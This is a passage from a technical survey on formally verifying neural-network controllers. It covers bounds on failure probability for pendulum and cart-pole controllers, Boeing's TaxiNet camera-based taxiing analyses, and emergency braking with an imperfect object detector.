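The program first uses a form of branch and bound to determine what the controller does in a box, since the network may push left in one part and right in another. It adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses "left" and positive where it doesn't, then calculates a lower and an upper limit on this output for the whole box. If both limits are negative, the network pushes left everywhere in the box, and if both are positive, it never pushes left there. If the limits have opposite signs, the program cuts the box in half across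 its longest side and tests each half.

The limits are approximate because of the network's units. Each unit outputs its input x if x is positive and zero otherwise. When x can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, the program uses three inequalities for the output y:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, these limits allow an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0, but with l = −0.1 and u = 0.1 they allow only up to 0.05. Smaller boxes therefore have more accurate limits, and the program can usually determine which action the network takes. It can never do so for a box that crosses the boundary where the network switches actions, so it stops splitting boxes at a chosen precision. For the final bound to be valid, the analysis must allow either action in the boxes that remain undecided.

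Next, the program calculates where each sub-box goes using interval arithmetic, which applies the equations of motion to ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if we ignore gravity and the motor, the new angle is the old angle plus the velocity, so angles from 0 to 2 degrees and velocities from 0 to 2 degrees per step give new angles from 0 to 4 degrees. The program calculates where each sub-box goes after a single push (probability 0.8) and after a double push (probability 0.2).

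The boxes and their successors form an MDP. Its choices represent the analyst's ignorance of which sub-box contains the true state, and the calculation always takes the most dangerous one. Write G(b, k) for the resulting bound on the failure probability from box b within k steps. The recursion works like the one for F(s, k), except that a box counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. For a safe box with steps remaining,

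G(b, k) = the largest value, over the sub-boxes of b, of 0.8 × G(box after one push, k − 1) + 0.2 × G(box after two pushes, k − 1)

Suppose a box has two sub-boxes, A and B. From A, a single push is harmless, but a double push leads to a box that contains an unsafe state, so the bound for A is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. From B, the two successors have bounds of 0.05 and 0.10, so the bound for B is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The bound for the whole box is the larger of the two, 0.2, which is more than three times too high for every state in B.

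Refinement corrects this kind of error by splitting the starting boxes whose bounds exceed a chosen threshold and rebuilding the part of the MDP that follows. If A and B become separate starting boxes, B gets its own bound of 0.06. Refinement ends when every starting box either has a bound below the threshold or is smaller than a set size.

### Why the bound is valid but can be loose

The proof that G is never too low is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, a state has failed only if it is unsafe, and any box that contains an unsafe state has a bound of 1. Suppose the bound is valid for k − 1 steps, and let s be a true state in some sub-box. The network's action there is known, and the states that s can reach by a single or a double push lie inside the two successor boxes, so the true risk from each of these states is no higher than the bound for its box. The true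 risk from s is therefore no higher than the average of the two bounds with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the largest average over all the sub-boxes can only raise the result.

The bound can be much too high because boxes include states that the machine can't reach. In the example above, a pole can reach an angle of 4 degrees only if its velocity was 2 degrees per step, but the new box also contains a motionless pole at 4 degrees. Half of the new box consists of such unreachable states, and if any of them is unsafe, the program treats the entire box as a failure.

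The worst case can also combine parts of different runs, because the calculation uses the most dangerous sub-box at each step, even if no single starting state leads through all of those sub-boxes.

MOSAIC has no lower bound to show how large these errors are. If it reports 0.33 for a starting box, the true risk could be as high as 0.33 or as low as zero. Some of the tools that Marzari and colleagues survey can produce a counterexample, a case in which the controller breaks the safety rule. An engineer using MOSAIC would have to look for one separately, for example by simulating runs from that box.

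### Seven steps

Bacci and Parker ran MOSAIC on a four-core computer with 64 gigabytes of memory and analysed seven steps. For the pendulum, the MDP had up to about 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. For the cart-pole, it had up to about 75,000 states. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart-pole.

The bound was zero in part of the pendulum's starting region, so the pole can't fall within seven steps from there, whatever faults occur. Refinement found more such areas. The bound was close to zero for most of the cart-pole's starting region, but it reached 0.33 in a few boxes.

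The cart-pole's MDP was smaller than the pendulum's even though the cart-pole has twice as many variables, probably because the size also depends on how often the boxes lie across a boundary where the network switches action. Refinement still requires more computation when there are more variables. Halving a box along every side gives 4 pieces for the pendulum and 16 for the cart-pole. It would give 32,768 for the racing drone Swift, whose estimated state is described by 15 numbers.

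The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Bacci reports that the pendulum analysis ran out of time beyond seven steps. If one starting box led to 160,000 boxes after seven steps and growth continued at the same rate, fourteen steps would produce about 25.6 billion. Seven steps would last only 0.14 seconds at the 0.02-second time step that Bacci uses for the cart-pole elsewhere in the thesis.

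A seven-step bound doesn't easily extend to a longer run. It applies only to runs that begin in the starting region, and the pole may be outside that region after seven steps. Even if the pole always returned by then, a bound of 1 per cent for every seven steps would allow a failure probability of about 76 per cent over 1,000 steps.

Simulation can cover those 1,000 steps with much less computation. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 simulated runs without a fall give an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent on the probability of a fall. But this bounds the average over the starting states the tester drew, so a small region where the pole nearly always falls could go unnoticed. MOSAIC's bound holds for every starting state in the box, which is its main advantage over simulation.

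### Sensor errors within a limit

Bacci's thesis also covers unreliable sensors, but with a different method that gives no failure probability. The sensor errors have a probability distribution during training, but Bacci uses only a limit on their size in the proof, which therefore holds for every error within that limit. Because there are no probabilities to add up, the proof can cover unlimited time.

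One of the test problems is a car that follows another car travelling at 28 metres a second. The network receives the following car's speed and its distance from the car in front, and either speeds the car up or slows it down. Bacci trained 22 controllers and allowed five minutes for each proof. With perfect sensing, the program proved 20 of them safe. When the measured distance could be wrong by up to 5 centimetres and the measured speed by up to 5 centimetres a second, it proved only 5 safe.

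The program either proves a controller safe or gives no answer, so some or all of the other 17 controllers may also have been safe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that few controllers stay safe when the readings are slightly wrong, though Bacci takes it as a sign of this and may be right.

The proofs also depended on the shape of the sets. Suppose the front car is between 20 and 30 metres along the road, and the other car is always 10 metres behind it. The rear car is then between 10 and 20 metres along. A box that stores these two ranges separately includes the case where both cars are at 20 metres, which is a crash. Plain boxes therefore didn't work for this problem, and Bacci used a shape that keeps track of the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds.

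### Sensor errors with probabilities

Sensor noise makes a failure probability harder to calculate because the true state no longer determines the action. For example, suppose a controller pushes left when the measured angle is above zero and right otherwise, and the sensor error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 degree. If the true angle is 1 degree, the controller pushes left with probability 0.84 and right with probability 0.16. If the true angle is 0, each probability is 0.5.

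The problem is still manageable from a single starting state. The motor carries out either of two possible commands once or twice, so each state has at most four successors. Over seven steps, there are at most 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences instead of 128. The number is finite even though the sensor can produce infinitely many readings, because a reading affects the pole only through the command.

But the program now needs the probability of each command. For the simple controller, a table of the normal distribution is enough. For a neural network, the program has to find all the readings that lead to "left" and add up their probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this kind of problem. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, divides the input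 space accordingly, and refines the division to obtain a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. The range applies to one use of the network, so a program that analyses whole runs would need such ranges for many states.

Within a box, the probability also varies from state to state. For true angles between 0 and 1 degree, the simple controller pushes left with a probability between 0.50 and 0.84. For angles between 0 and 0.1 degrees, the probability is between 0.50 and 0.54. An interval MDP can represent such ranges, but the program may have to use very small boxes to make the ranges narrow enough to be useful.

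Other kinds of continuous noise do lead to infinitely many successors. Gusts of wind can push the pole by any amount, and a controller that can choose any force will respond slightly differently to every reading. The program then can't list all the sequences, even from a single starting state.

### Controllers that choose at random

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended their approach to controllers that choose their actions at random, such as one that pushes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3. Designers use such controllers to deal with opponents or incomplete information, among other reasons. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds a model from every action that has a probability above zero. Continuous regions are again difficult because the probabilities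 vary within a box.

Bacci and Parker calculate the lowest and highest probability of each action across the states in a box and use these as the ranges of an interval MDP. The ranges come from differences between states in the same box, whereas other methods estimate them from data. If the two probabilities differ by more than a limit set by the analyst, the program splits the box.

This calculation is much like the one for a noisy sensor. If the sensor errors are independent from step to step, a fixed controller with a noisy sensor also takes each action with some probability that depends on the true state. But Bacci and Parker's controllers receive the true state, without sensor noise. The thesis notes that the methods for sensors, actuators and random policies could be combined, but treats each separately because of the computation required.

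The 2022 experiments show how much the bound can depend on the settings. Besides boxes, the program can use octagons, which also limit the sum and difference of two variables. It can save time by merging a new set of states into an earlier one that contains it, but this may raise the bound.

| Problem | Steps | Shape | Merging | Permitted spread | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
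| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Boxes | No | 0.1 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | Yes | 0.1 | 0 | 33 |
| Following a car | 7 | Boxes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Following a car | 7 | Octagons | No | 0.33 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Boxes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.057 | 71 |

In the bouncing-ball problem, the controller hits a ball with a paddle to keep it bouncing. Using octagons, the program proves that the controller can't fail within 20 steps from any state in the starting region. Using boxes and merging, it gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the probability of failure. Both results are valid, but an engineer who saw only the second might reject a good controller.

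For the pendulum, the new method couldn't analyse seven steps within the three hours allowed, so it didn't even reach MOSAIC's horizon. According to Bacci, the optimisation that the new method uses to analyse the network is far slower than MOSAIC's approximation.

### Continuous noise and newer methods

Dividing the range of the noise into cells reduces infinitely many possible values to a finite number of outcomes. In an example from *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) divide noise uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 into five equal cells, each with probability 0.2. For each cell, they calculate which regions of the state space the system can reach from its current region.

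They also show how an ordinary interval MDP can lose information. In their example, noise from the fifth cell always sends the system to region 5 or region 6, depending on the exact state and noise. The probability of reaching each region, taken alone, could therefore be zero. Because an interval MDP stores a separate range for each region, its worst case can set both probabilities to zero at once, even though they must sum to at least 0.2.

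Gracia and Lahijanian instead assign the probability of 0.2 to the pair of regions and assume the worse of the two. They prove that this gives tighter bounds than an interval MDP for the same division of states and noise. MOSAIC already does something similar. It assigns a fixed probability of 0.2 to the box that a double push leads to, then assumes the worst sub-box within it.

Their method also divides the state space only once, at the beginning, so the model doesn't grow with the number of steps. But it still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, the pendulum would have 10,000 regions and the cart-pole 100 million. The method also requires noise that is independent from step to step and has a known distribution. It is meant to design a controller that chooses from a finite set of commands, so it doesn't directly verify a neural network that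 has already been trained.

A controller can also be trained to be easier to verify. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) starts with a controller that has performed safely in tests and trains it further to try to make it provably safe. The controller steers by camera images, which have far too many pixels to divide the range of each one into boxes, so an image generator replaces the camera during training and verification. The proof applies to the generated images, and someone still has to show that the real camera produces similar ones.

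## An aircraft steered along a taxiway by camera

Boeing developed the neural network TaxiNet for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along the painted centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers based on these estimates, using a simple handwritten rule rather than one learned by reinforcement learning.

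The pendulum network received two numbers and the cart-pole network four, so Bacci and Parker could divide the possible values into boxes. A TaxiNet picture consists of 216,000 numbers (360 by 200 pixels in three colours), and no equation describes how a taxiway looks from every position in every light. Researchers therefore try to verify the closed loop without a detailed model of the camera. Some count how often the network is wrong and use the frequencies in a Markov chain. Others assume a limit on the network's errors and try to prove that errors within that limit cannot take the aircraft off the taxiway.

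### Shadows, dawn and a crossing runway

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an early version of TaxiNet in the flight simulator X-Plane, which generated the camera images and simulated the aircraft's movement. Each run began at a random time between 6 am and 6 pm, in random weather, with the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline of a runway and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. The aircraft had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. It succeeded in only 55.2 per cent of about 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

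The network did badly in the dim light of early morning, and also where a second runway crossed the first and hid its markings. More surprisingly, it did badly on clear afternoons, when the pictures were bright. The aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture after noon, and when the team repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the strong afternoon swings in performance disappeared. They then reran the failed cases, giving the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused all the failures.

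Retraining on pictures from more varied conditions helped a great deal. The best retrained version met the requirement in 83 per cent of runs and left the runway in 0.6 per cent, although it still had trouble at the crossing. As with domain randomization, these averages depend on how often the team sampled difficult conditions, such as early morning.

### A table in place of the camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each possible estimate for each true position of the aircraft. The table combines errors from all causes, including glare, a dirty lens and the network itself, so the calculation does not distinguish between them.

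The team divided the positions into bands to keep the table small. The aircraft's offset is "centre" up to 1.6 metres from the line, "left" or "right" up to 4.8 metres, and "far left" or "far right" up to 8 metres. Its heading is "straight" up to about 11.7 degrees from the line's direction and "left" or "right" up to 35 degrees. The five offset bands and three heading bands give 15 states. Beyond 8 metres the aircraft has left the taxiway, and beyond 35 degrees it would be hard to manoeuvre, so both count as failures.

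Boeing supplied 11,108 test images for which the true position was known. The team ran each one through the network and counted the estimates. For the heading, they found:

| True heading | Images | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

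The network put the heading in the correct band for 70 per cent of the images. When the aircraft points straight ahead, the network is about fourteen times more likely to report a left heading than a right one, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect is due to the position of the camera. The estimated offset was in the correct band for 62 per cent of the images. Most of the offset errors were between neighbouring bands, and the network confused the left side of the taxiway with the right in only 8 images.

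The controller receives an estimated offset and heading and chooses one of three commands. It treats "far left" like "left" and "far right" like "right":

| Estimated offset | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Turn right | Turn right | Go straight |
| Centre | Turn right | Go straight | Turn left |
| Right | Go straight | Turn left | Turn left |

A simple model of the aircraft gives the next state for each command. Once the table replaces the camera and network, the whole loop is a Markov chain. The chain's size depends on the number of bands, not the size of the network. The same method would work for a network a thousand times larger, since the analyst needs only the network's outputs for the test images.

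### Two steering decisions by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and points straight ahead. According to the counts, the network then estimates the offset as "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.010. The model treats errors in offset and heading as independent, so their probabilities multiply. The controller turns right in three cases: the network reports that the aircraft is centred and heading left, left of centre and straight, or left of centre and heading left. The probability of a right turn is therefore

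0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.304 = 0.266

The same method gives a probability of 0.121 for a left turn and 0.614 for going straight. So an aircraft in a perfect position turns unnecessarily almost two times in five. More than two thirds of those turns are to the right, because the network so often outputs a left heading when the aircraft is pointing straight.

In the model, a right turn from this position puts the aircraft in the right-hand band with a right heading. If the controller turns right again, the aircraft exceeds the 35-degree limit. For this to happen, the network must now report that the aircraft is centred and heading left, or left of centre and not heading right. With the probabilities for the new state, this gives

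0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.0368

The probability of two right turns in a row is 0.266 × 0.0368 = 0.0098. Two left turns in a row would also exceed the heading limit, but they add only about five in a million because the network recognises a left heading so reliably. The aircraft therefore has about a 0.98 per cent chance of exceeding the limit at the second decision, and nearly all of this risk comes from one kind of mistake. An engineer couldn't have worked this out from the 70 per cent heading accuracy alone.

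A third decision raises the figure to about 1.7 per cent. By then the aircraft can also have left the taxiway, with a probability of about 0.9 per cent. This usually happens when it has drifted into the far right band, heading right, and the controller steers straight ahead.

These numbers would be alarming for a real aircraft, but the model is very coarse. A single command changes the modelled aircraft's sideways position and heading by a whole band each. A real aircraft turns gradually, and its controller might use the next picture to correct a mistake before the aircraft had moved a metre. The figures are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents.

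### Discarding doubtful pictures

Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to recognise, during operation, the images on which the network was more likely to be wrong. They recorded the activity of 160 units in the last layers of the network on a separate set of 5,554 images. A learning program then looked for combinations of values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One combination, defined by limits on the values of seven units, occurred in 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

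The team used rules of this kind as a check that runs while the aircraft is moving. If an image matches one of the rules, the system discards it and takes another. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1 per cent passed the check. On those images, heading accuracy was 76 per cent, up from 70, and offset accuracy was 66 per cent, up from 62.

The check cuts the two-step failure probability by more than half, from 0.0098 to 0.0043. This figure is the product of the probabilities of the two right turns. The first falls from 0.266 to 0.237. The second falls more sharply, from 0.0368 to 0.0181, because the check removes many of the pictures in which the network mistakes a right heading for a left one. The share of such mistakes drops from 10.7 to 4.8 per cent.

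After ten failed checks in a row, the system stops the aircraft. If each picture fails independently with probability 0.179, this happens about three times in 100 million decisions. But ten pictures taken from the same place in the same low sun would probably all fail together, so the model probably understates how often the aircraft would stop. Stopping is mainly an inconvenience, but it can be dangerous on a crossing runway.

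There are alternatives to discarding a doubtful picture. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a simulated taxiing task with the same 15 states and applies conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### What the counts assume

The frequencies in the table are estimates, and some are based on few images. For example, only 398 of the 11,108 images show the taxiway from the far left band. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also calculated confidence intervals for the failure probability, using a program called FACT that takes the counts as input. A small count gives a wide range for the corresponding probability, and FACT calculates how much the failure probability could vary as a result.

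This took far more computing time than calculating the failure probability itself. PRISM, a standard program for analysing Markov chains, needed less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of N = 30, while FACT could not get beyond N = 4 within two hours. In the published code, N = 4 allows only three steering decisions, so the confidence intervals cover little more than the sum above.

None of the 2,101 images with a left heading was mistaken for a right heading, but by the 3/n rule the true probability of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14 per cent. The team left out transitions with zero counts because they slowed FACT down too much. In the one case where the team could compare, including them hardly changed the interval. In the hand calculation, a probability of 0.14 per cent would likewise raise the two-step figure by only about 0.01 percentage points.

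The confidence intervals account for the limited number of test images, but not for the possibility that the images don't represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from those conditions, and that the conditions never change. If many of the 11,108 images came from a few runs on sunny days, they would contain much less information than the same number of independent samples, and none about fog.

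The Markov chain also samples errors independently at each step. If an aircraft is pointing right, the probability of two consecutive false reports of a left heading from the same position is therefore 0.107², or about 1.1 per cent. If a shadow that stays in the picture causes the error, the true probability is close to 10.7 per cent. An emergency braking system can have the same problem when its detector misses a pedestrian in several consecutive pictures.

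### When the light changes

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the correct band for 91.25 per cent of the bright images and 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. The earlier analysis had averaged these two very different situations into a single figure of 70 per cent.

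They also counted offset and heading errors together instead of assuming that the two are independent. When the aircraft was centred and straight in bright light, the network's estimate was correct for 964 images and gave a false left heading with a correct offset for 44. In the dark, the estimate was correct for 499 images and had the same error for 621. So in the dark, a centred and straight aircraft is more likely to be instructed to turn right than to go straight.

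Watson and colleagues built one Markov chain from each set of images. They defined a scenario as a lighting condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, here 20. For every starting state, they calculated the probability of failure during the scenario and the probability of ending in each of the other states without a failure. With these probabilities, an analyst can join scenarios together without going through the individual steps again.

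The paper illustrates this with a small example that has only two safe states. From state 1, a scenario leads to failure with probability 0.2, back to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to state 2 with probability 0.2. From state 2, it leads to failure with probability 0.1. If the scenario happens twice, the failure probability from state 1 is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The first term represents failure in the first scenario. The other terms represent failure in the second scenario, after the system has survived the first and reached state 1 or state 2. The numbers could be different in the second scenario, for instance because the light has changed.

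For TaxiNet, the team calculated the worst result for an aircraft that starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90 per cent and otherwise in any other state:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The order of light and dark matters, presumably because an aircraft that starts in a bad position can correct it in good light before it gets dark. When the team required only that the aircraft probably start near the centre, the difference grew, with 37.1 per cent for bright then dark and 57.0 per cent for dark then bright.

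In the last row, the model redraws the lighting at random at each step, in proportion to the numbers of bright and dark images in the collection. No aircraft taxies in lighting that changes this way. The result, 30.7 per cent, is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The same problem arose with the fleet of platform robots when a model redrew the condition of their tyres at each step. Separate results for bright and dark conditions are also more useful to an engineer, because they suggest using the system only in good light.

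An airport can't always predict the order of bright and dark periods, for example on a day with broken cloud. Watson and colleagues therefore derived a bound that holds for any order. They look for a condition on the aircraft's likely position with two properties. If the condition holds at the start of a scenario, the failure probability during that scenario is at most ε. And if the aircraft gets through the scenario without failing, the condition holds again at the end. A program can check both properties. The probability of surviving each scenario is then at least 1 − ε, so over k scenarios the failure probability is at most

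1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright light alone, a condition with ε = 0.01 was suitable, which gives a bound of 9.6 per cent for ten scenarios, or 200 steps. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε = 0.306 was used, and the bound is already 84 per cent after five scenarios. That bound is valid, but little can be learned from it except that the system shouldn't operate in the dark. Even a low bound may be well above the true figure, because it is calculated as if every scenario carried the highest permitted risk.

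Summarising the bright and dark scenarios took about 80 seconds on an ordinary laptop, and joining them took almost no extra time. Gathering the data is more work, since each lighting condition needs its own labelled images for every state. The method also treats the light as either bright or dark, although it fades gradually at dusk. Watson and colleagues list gradual changes as future work and advise readers to take the high failure probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are so simplified.

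### Safe for every error within a limit

A proof that allows any error up to a certain size needs no table of probabilities. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a method for such proofs, called RoVer-CoRe, and aircraft taxiing is the first of its two case studies. The task is the same, but the study uses a different network from Boeing's and a public collection of simulated runway pictures. The aircraft moves at 5 metres a second, starts centred and straight, and fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline within 20 seconds.

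The controller is again a simple formula:

turning rate = tan(a × estimated offset + b × estimated heading)

Both a and b are negative, so the aircraft turns back towards the line, and it turns harder when their magnitudes are larger. The analysis adds an error to each estimate and treats the errors as chosen by an opponent trying to force the aircraft off the runway.

Write V(x, t) for the smallest distance from the 10-metre limit that the aircraft reaches between time t and the end of the run, if it is in state x at time t and the errors are as harmful as possible. At the end of the run, this is just its present distance from the limit. The program works backwards from there in small time steps. In simplified form,

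V(x, t) = the smaller of the present distance from the limit and the lowest V(x′, t + Δt)

where x′ stands for every next state that the permitted errors can produce. If V is above zero at the start, no sequence of permitted errors can take the aircraft off the runway. The recursion resembles the one for the failure probability F, with the worst case in place of the average. Because the controller is so simple, the program can find the worst error directly by a formula.

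Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test pictures and set error limits wide enough to include a given share of them. They could prove the starting state safe with limits that included up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors. With limits that included 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for the original values of a and b but succeeded for others, so the method can also help to design a controller. Among the controllers that failed, one that reacted too strongly to its estimated offset overcorrected when the estimate was wrong. Another relied too much on its estimated heading and drifted off the runway while that estimate was parallel to the line.

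The 99.68 per cent is the share of individual errors that the proof covers, not the probability of a safe run. If the camera takes one picture a second, the probability that a run of 20 pictures contains at least one error beyond the limits is at most 20 × 0.32 = 6.4 per cent, even if the errors are not independent. A run is safe if every error stays within the limits, so 6.4 per cent is also an upper bound on the probability of failure. At ten pictures a second, the same run has 200 pictures and the bound rises to 64 per cent, which is nearly useless. Both calculations ignore how far the aircraft moves between pictures. The true probability of failure is probably much lower in both cases, since one large error rarely sends an aircraft off the runway.

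The advantage over the Markov chain is that errors can persist. The opponent can hold the estimate two metres too far to the left for all 20 seconds if that does the most harm, so the proof allows for causes such as a shadow that lasts all afternoon. But the limits on the error come from test pictures, so they may be too narrow in light that those pictures don't include.

Random simulation is a poor substitute for this search. In the second case study, a rover drives around obstacles at night, and its position error grows while its headlights are off. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The simulations missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found, because random errors rarely push in the same harmful direction for several seconds. The team then used RoVer-CoRe to calculate how long the rover could safely drive in the dark before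 switching on its lights.

RoVer-CoRe also avoids the unreachable states that loosened MOSAIC's bounds for the pendulum, because it calculates V on a fixed grid instead of enclosing the possible states in boxes or similar shapes. In a test with a rover and one obstacle, an established tool that uses such shapes marked a region as unsafe that was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's. For the aircraft, the grid had 101 points in each of three variables, about a million in all, and each calculation took two seconds or less on a graphics processor. Each additional variable, such as speed or the angle of the nose wheel, would multiply the number of points by about a hundred. A controller that is itself a neural network would need another analysis to bound its commands, which makes the result more conservative.

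Engineers can also work out how accurate the perception must be for the loop to be safe, which gives the network's designers a target. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet. But Watson and colleagues point out that such requirements can't show how large the risk is when the network fails to meet them.

### Models of the picture itself

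All the methods so far reduce the picture to an estimate with an error. They don't work for a controller that turns pixels directly into commands, because it has no intermediate estimate, so the analyst has to describe the pictures themselves.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, use geometry to calculate limits on the pictures a controller could receive. They trained controllers by reinforcement learning on pictures of a cart-pole, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm, not on taxiing. Their program separates each picture into moving parts, such as the cart and the pole. If the pole's angle is between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, the program calculates the lower and upper limits of every pixel's brightness over that range. It then combines the limits for each part into limits for the whole picture. From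 these it calculates which commands the network could give and which states could follow, and repeats the process from those states.

The result includes every state the system can reach and doesn't rely on a sample of pictures. Earlier methods often allowed each pixel to change by a small fixed amount, which suits camera noise but not movement. A slight tilt of the camera changes almost every pixel, many of them completely. The geometric limits allow for exactly the changes that movement would cause.

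Calculating the limits for pictures of 100 by 100 pixels took about 17 seconds for the cart-pole and 26 for the swinging arm. The sets of reachable states became looser with every step, and they loosened faster for larger pictures. Estornell and colleagues say the method is best suited to simulators, where the program has access to the true state and can separate the picture into its parts. Their experiments varied only the position of objects. A real taxiway also has rain, tyre marks and changing light, and nobody can list all its parts in advance.

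A neural network can learn to draw such scenes instead. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) joins a taxiing controller to an image generator. The combined network takes only four inputs: the aircraft's offset, its heading, and two numbers that change how the image looks. A general-purpose tool can check the network's steering command over whole ranges of these inputs, but only for one decision at a time.

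The two numbers for the appearance have no definite meaning, so even when a proof covers all their values, an engineer can't tell which weather it covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, trained an image generator whose inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting. It reproduced unseen pictures of the taxiway more accurately than the earlier generator. They applied their method to whole runs on a different task, emergency braking. With colour pictures, it classified more than 80 per cent of the starting states as safe or unsafe. For the rest, it could neither prove safety nor find a failure. They note that the guarantee still depends on how faithful the generated pictures are.

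The afternoon shadow that Fremont and colleagues discovered would be hard for any of these methods to handle. A table of error probabilities reflects the shadow only if enough of the test images contain it, and even then the shadow needs its own scenario because the errors last for hours. Lin and colleagues' proof allows for lasting errors, but the shadow may cause errors so large that the aircraft can't be proved safe under any limit that includes them. An image generator has to draw the shadow in the right place for the time of day, and its builders must first know that the shadow matters. Fremont and colleagues learned that it did by running the whole system in a simulator several thousand times and examining the images from failed runs.

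## Emergency braking with an imperfect object detector

TaxiNet always gives the controller an estimate, even if a poor one, but the detector in an emergency braking system can miss an obstacle completely, leaving the controller with nothing to react to. *TRIM* (2026), which is about monitoring such detectors, calls this failure silent because the planning software gets no sign that the detector missed an object.

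Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, study a car that must stop before an obstacle that its detector sometimes misses. The braking rule is fixed and only the detector is learned. They ask which error probabilities a proof may use for the detector. The TaxiNet table mostly consisted of unadjusted observed frequencies, but if an observed frequency happens to be more favourable than the true probability, the calculation will be too optimistic.

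### Three chances to brake

In a much simplified example, a car drives at 20 metres a second and processes one picture every half second, so it covers 10 metres between pictures. Once it detects an obstacle, it brakes fully and stops within 25 metres. If the pictures come at 49, 39 and 29 metres from the obstacle, the car has three chances to detect it in time. Detecting it in the next picture, at 19 metres, would be too late.

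A tester has 100 images from around each of these distances, and the detector finds the obstacle in 60, 80 and 95 of them. If misses are independent, the crash probability is

0.40 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.004

or 0.4 per cent. There are two gaps between this figure and a proof.

The detection rates come from a limited number of images. If the true rate at 29 metres were 90 per cent, a test on 100 images would have about a 6 per cent chance of showing 95 or more detections. With 95 detections, the tester would report half the true crash probability. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls on analysts to quantify how uncertain such estimates are.

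The other gap would remain even with unlimited data. Nobody collects images at every exact distance, so analysts group distances into bins, and the detection rate changes inside each bin. Take a detector whose true rate at distance d is

rate(d) = 1 / (1 + exp((d − 52.5) / 8))

This is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always stays between 0 and 1. Here it falls from 98 per cent at 20 metres to 58 per cent at 50, and it fits the three counts above well.

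With bins 10 metres wide, the average miss rates are 28.7 per cent between 40 and 50 metres, 10.6 per cent between 30 and 40, and 3.3 per cent between 20 and 30. Multiplying them gives a crash probability of 0.10 per cent. But a car that takes pictures at 50, 40 and 30 metres is at the far edge of a bin every time, where the miss rates are 42.3, 17.3 and 5.7 per cent. Its true crash probability is 0.41 per cent, four times as high. The errors don't cancel out, because the car moves exactly one bin between pictures.

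### An interval for each bin

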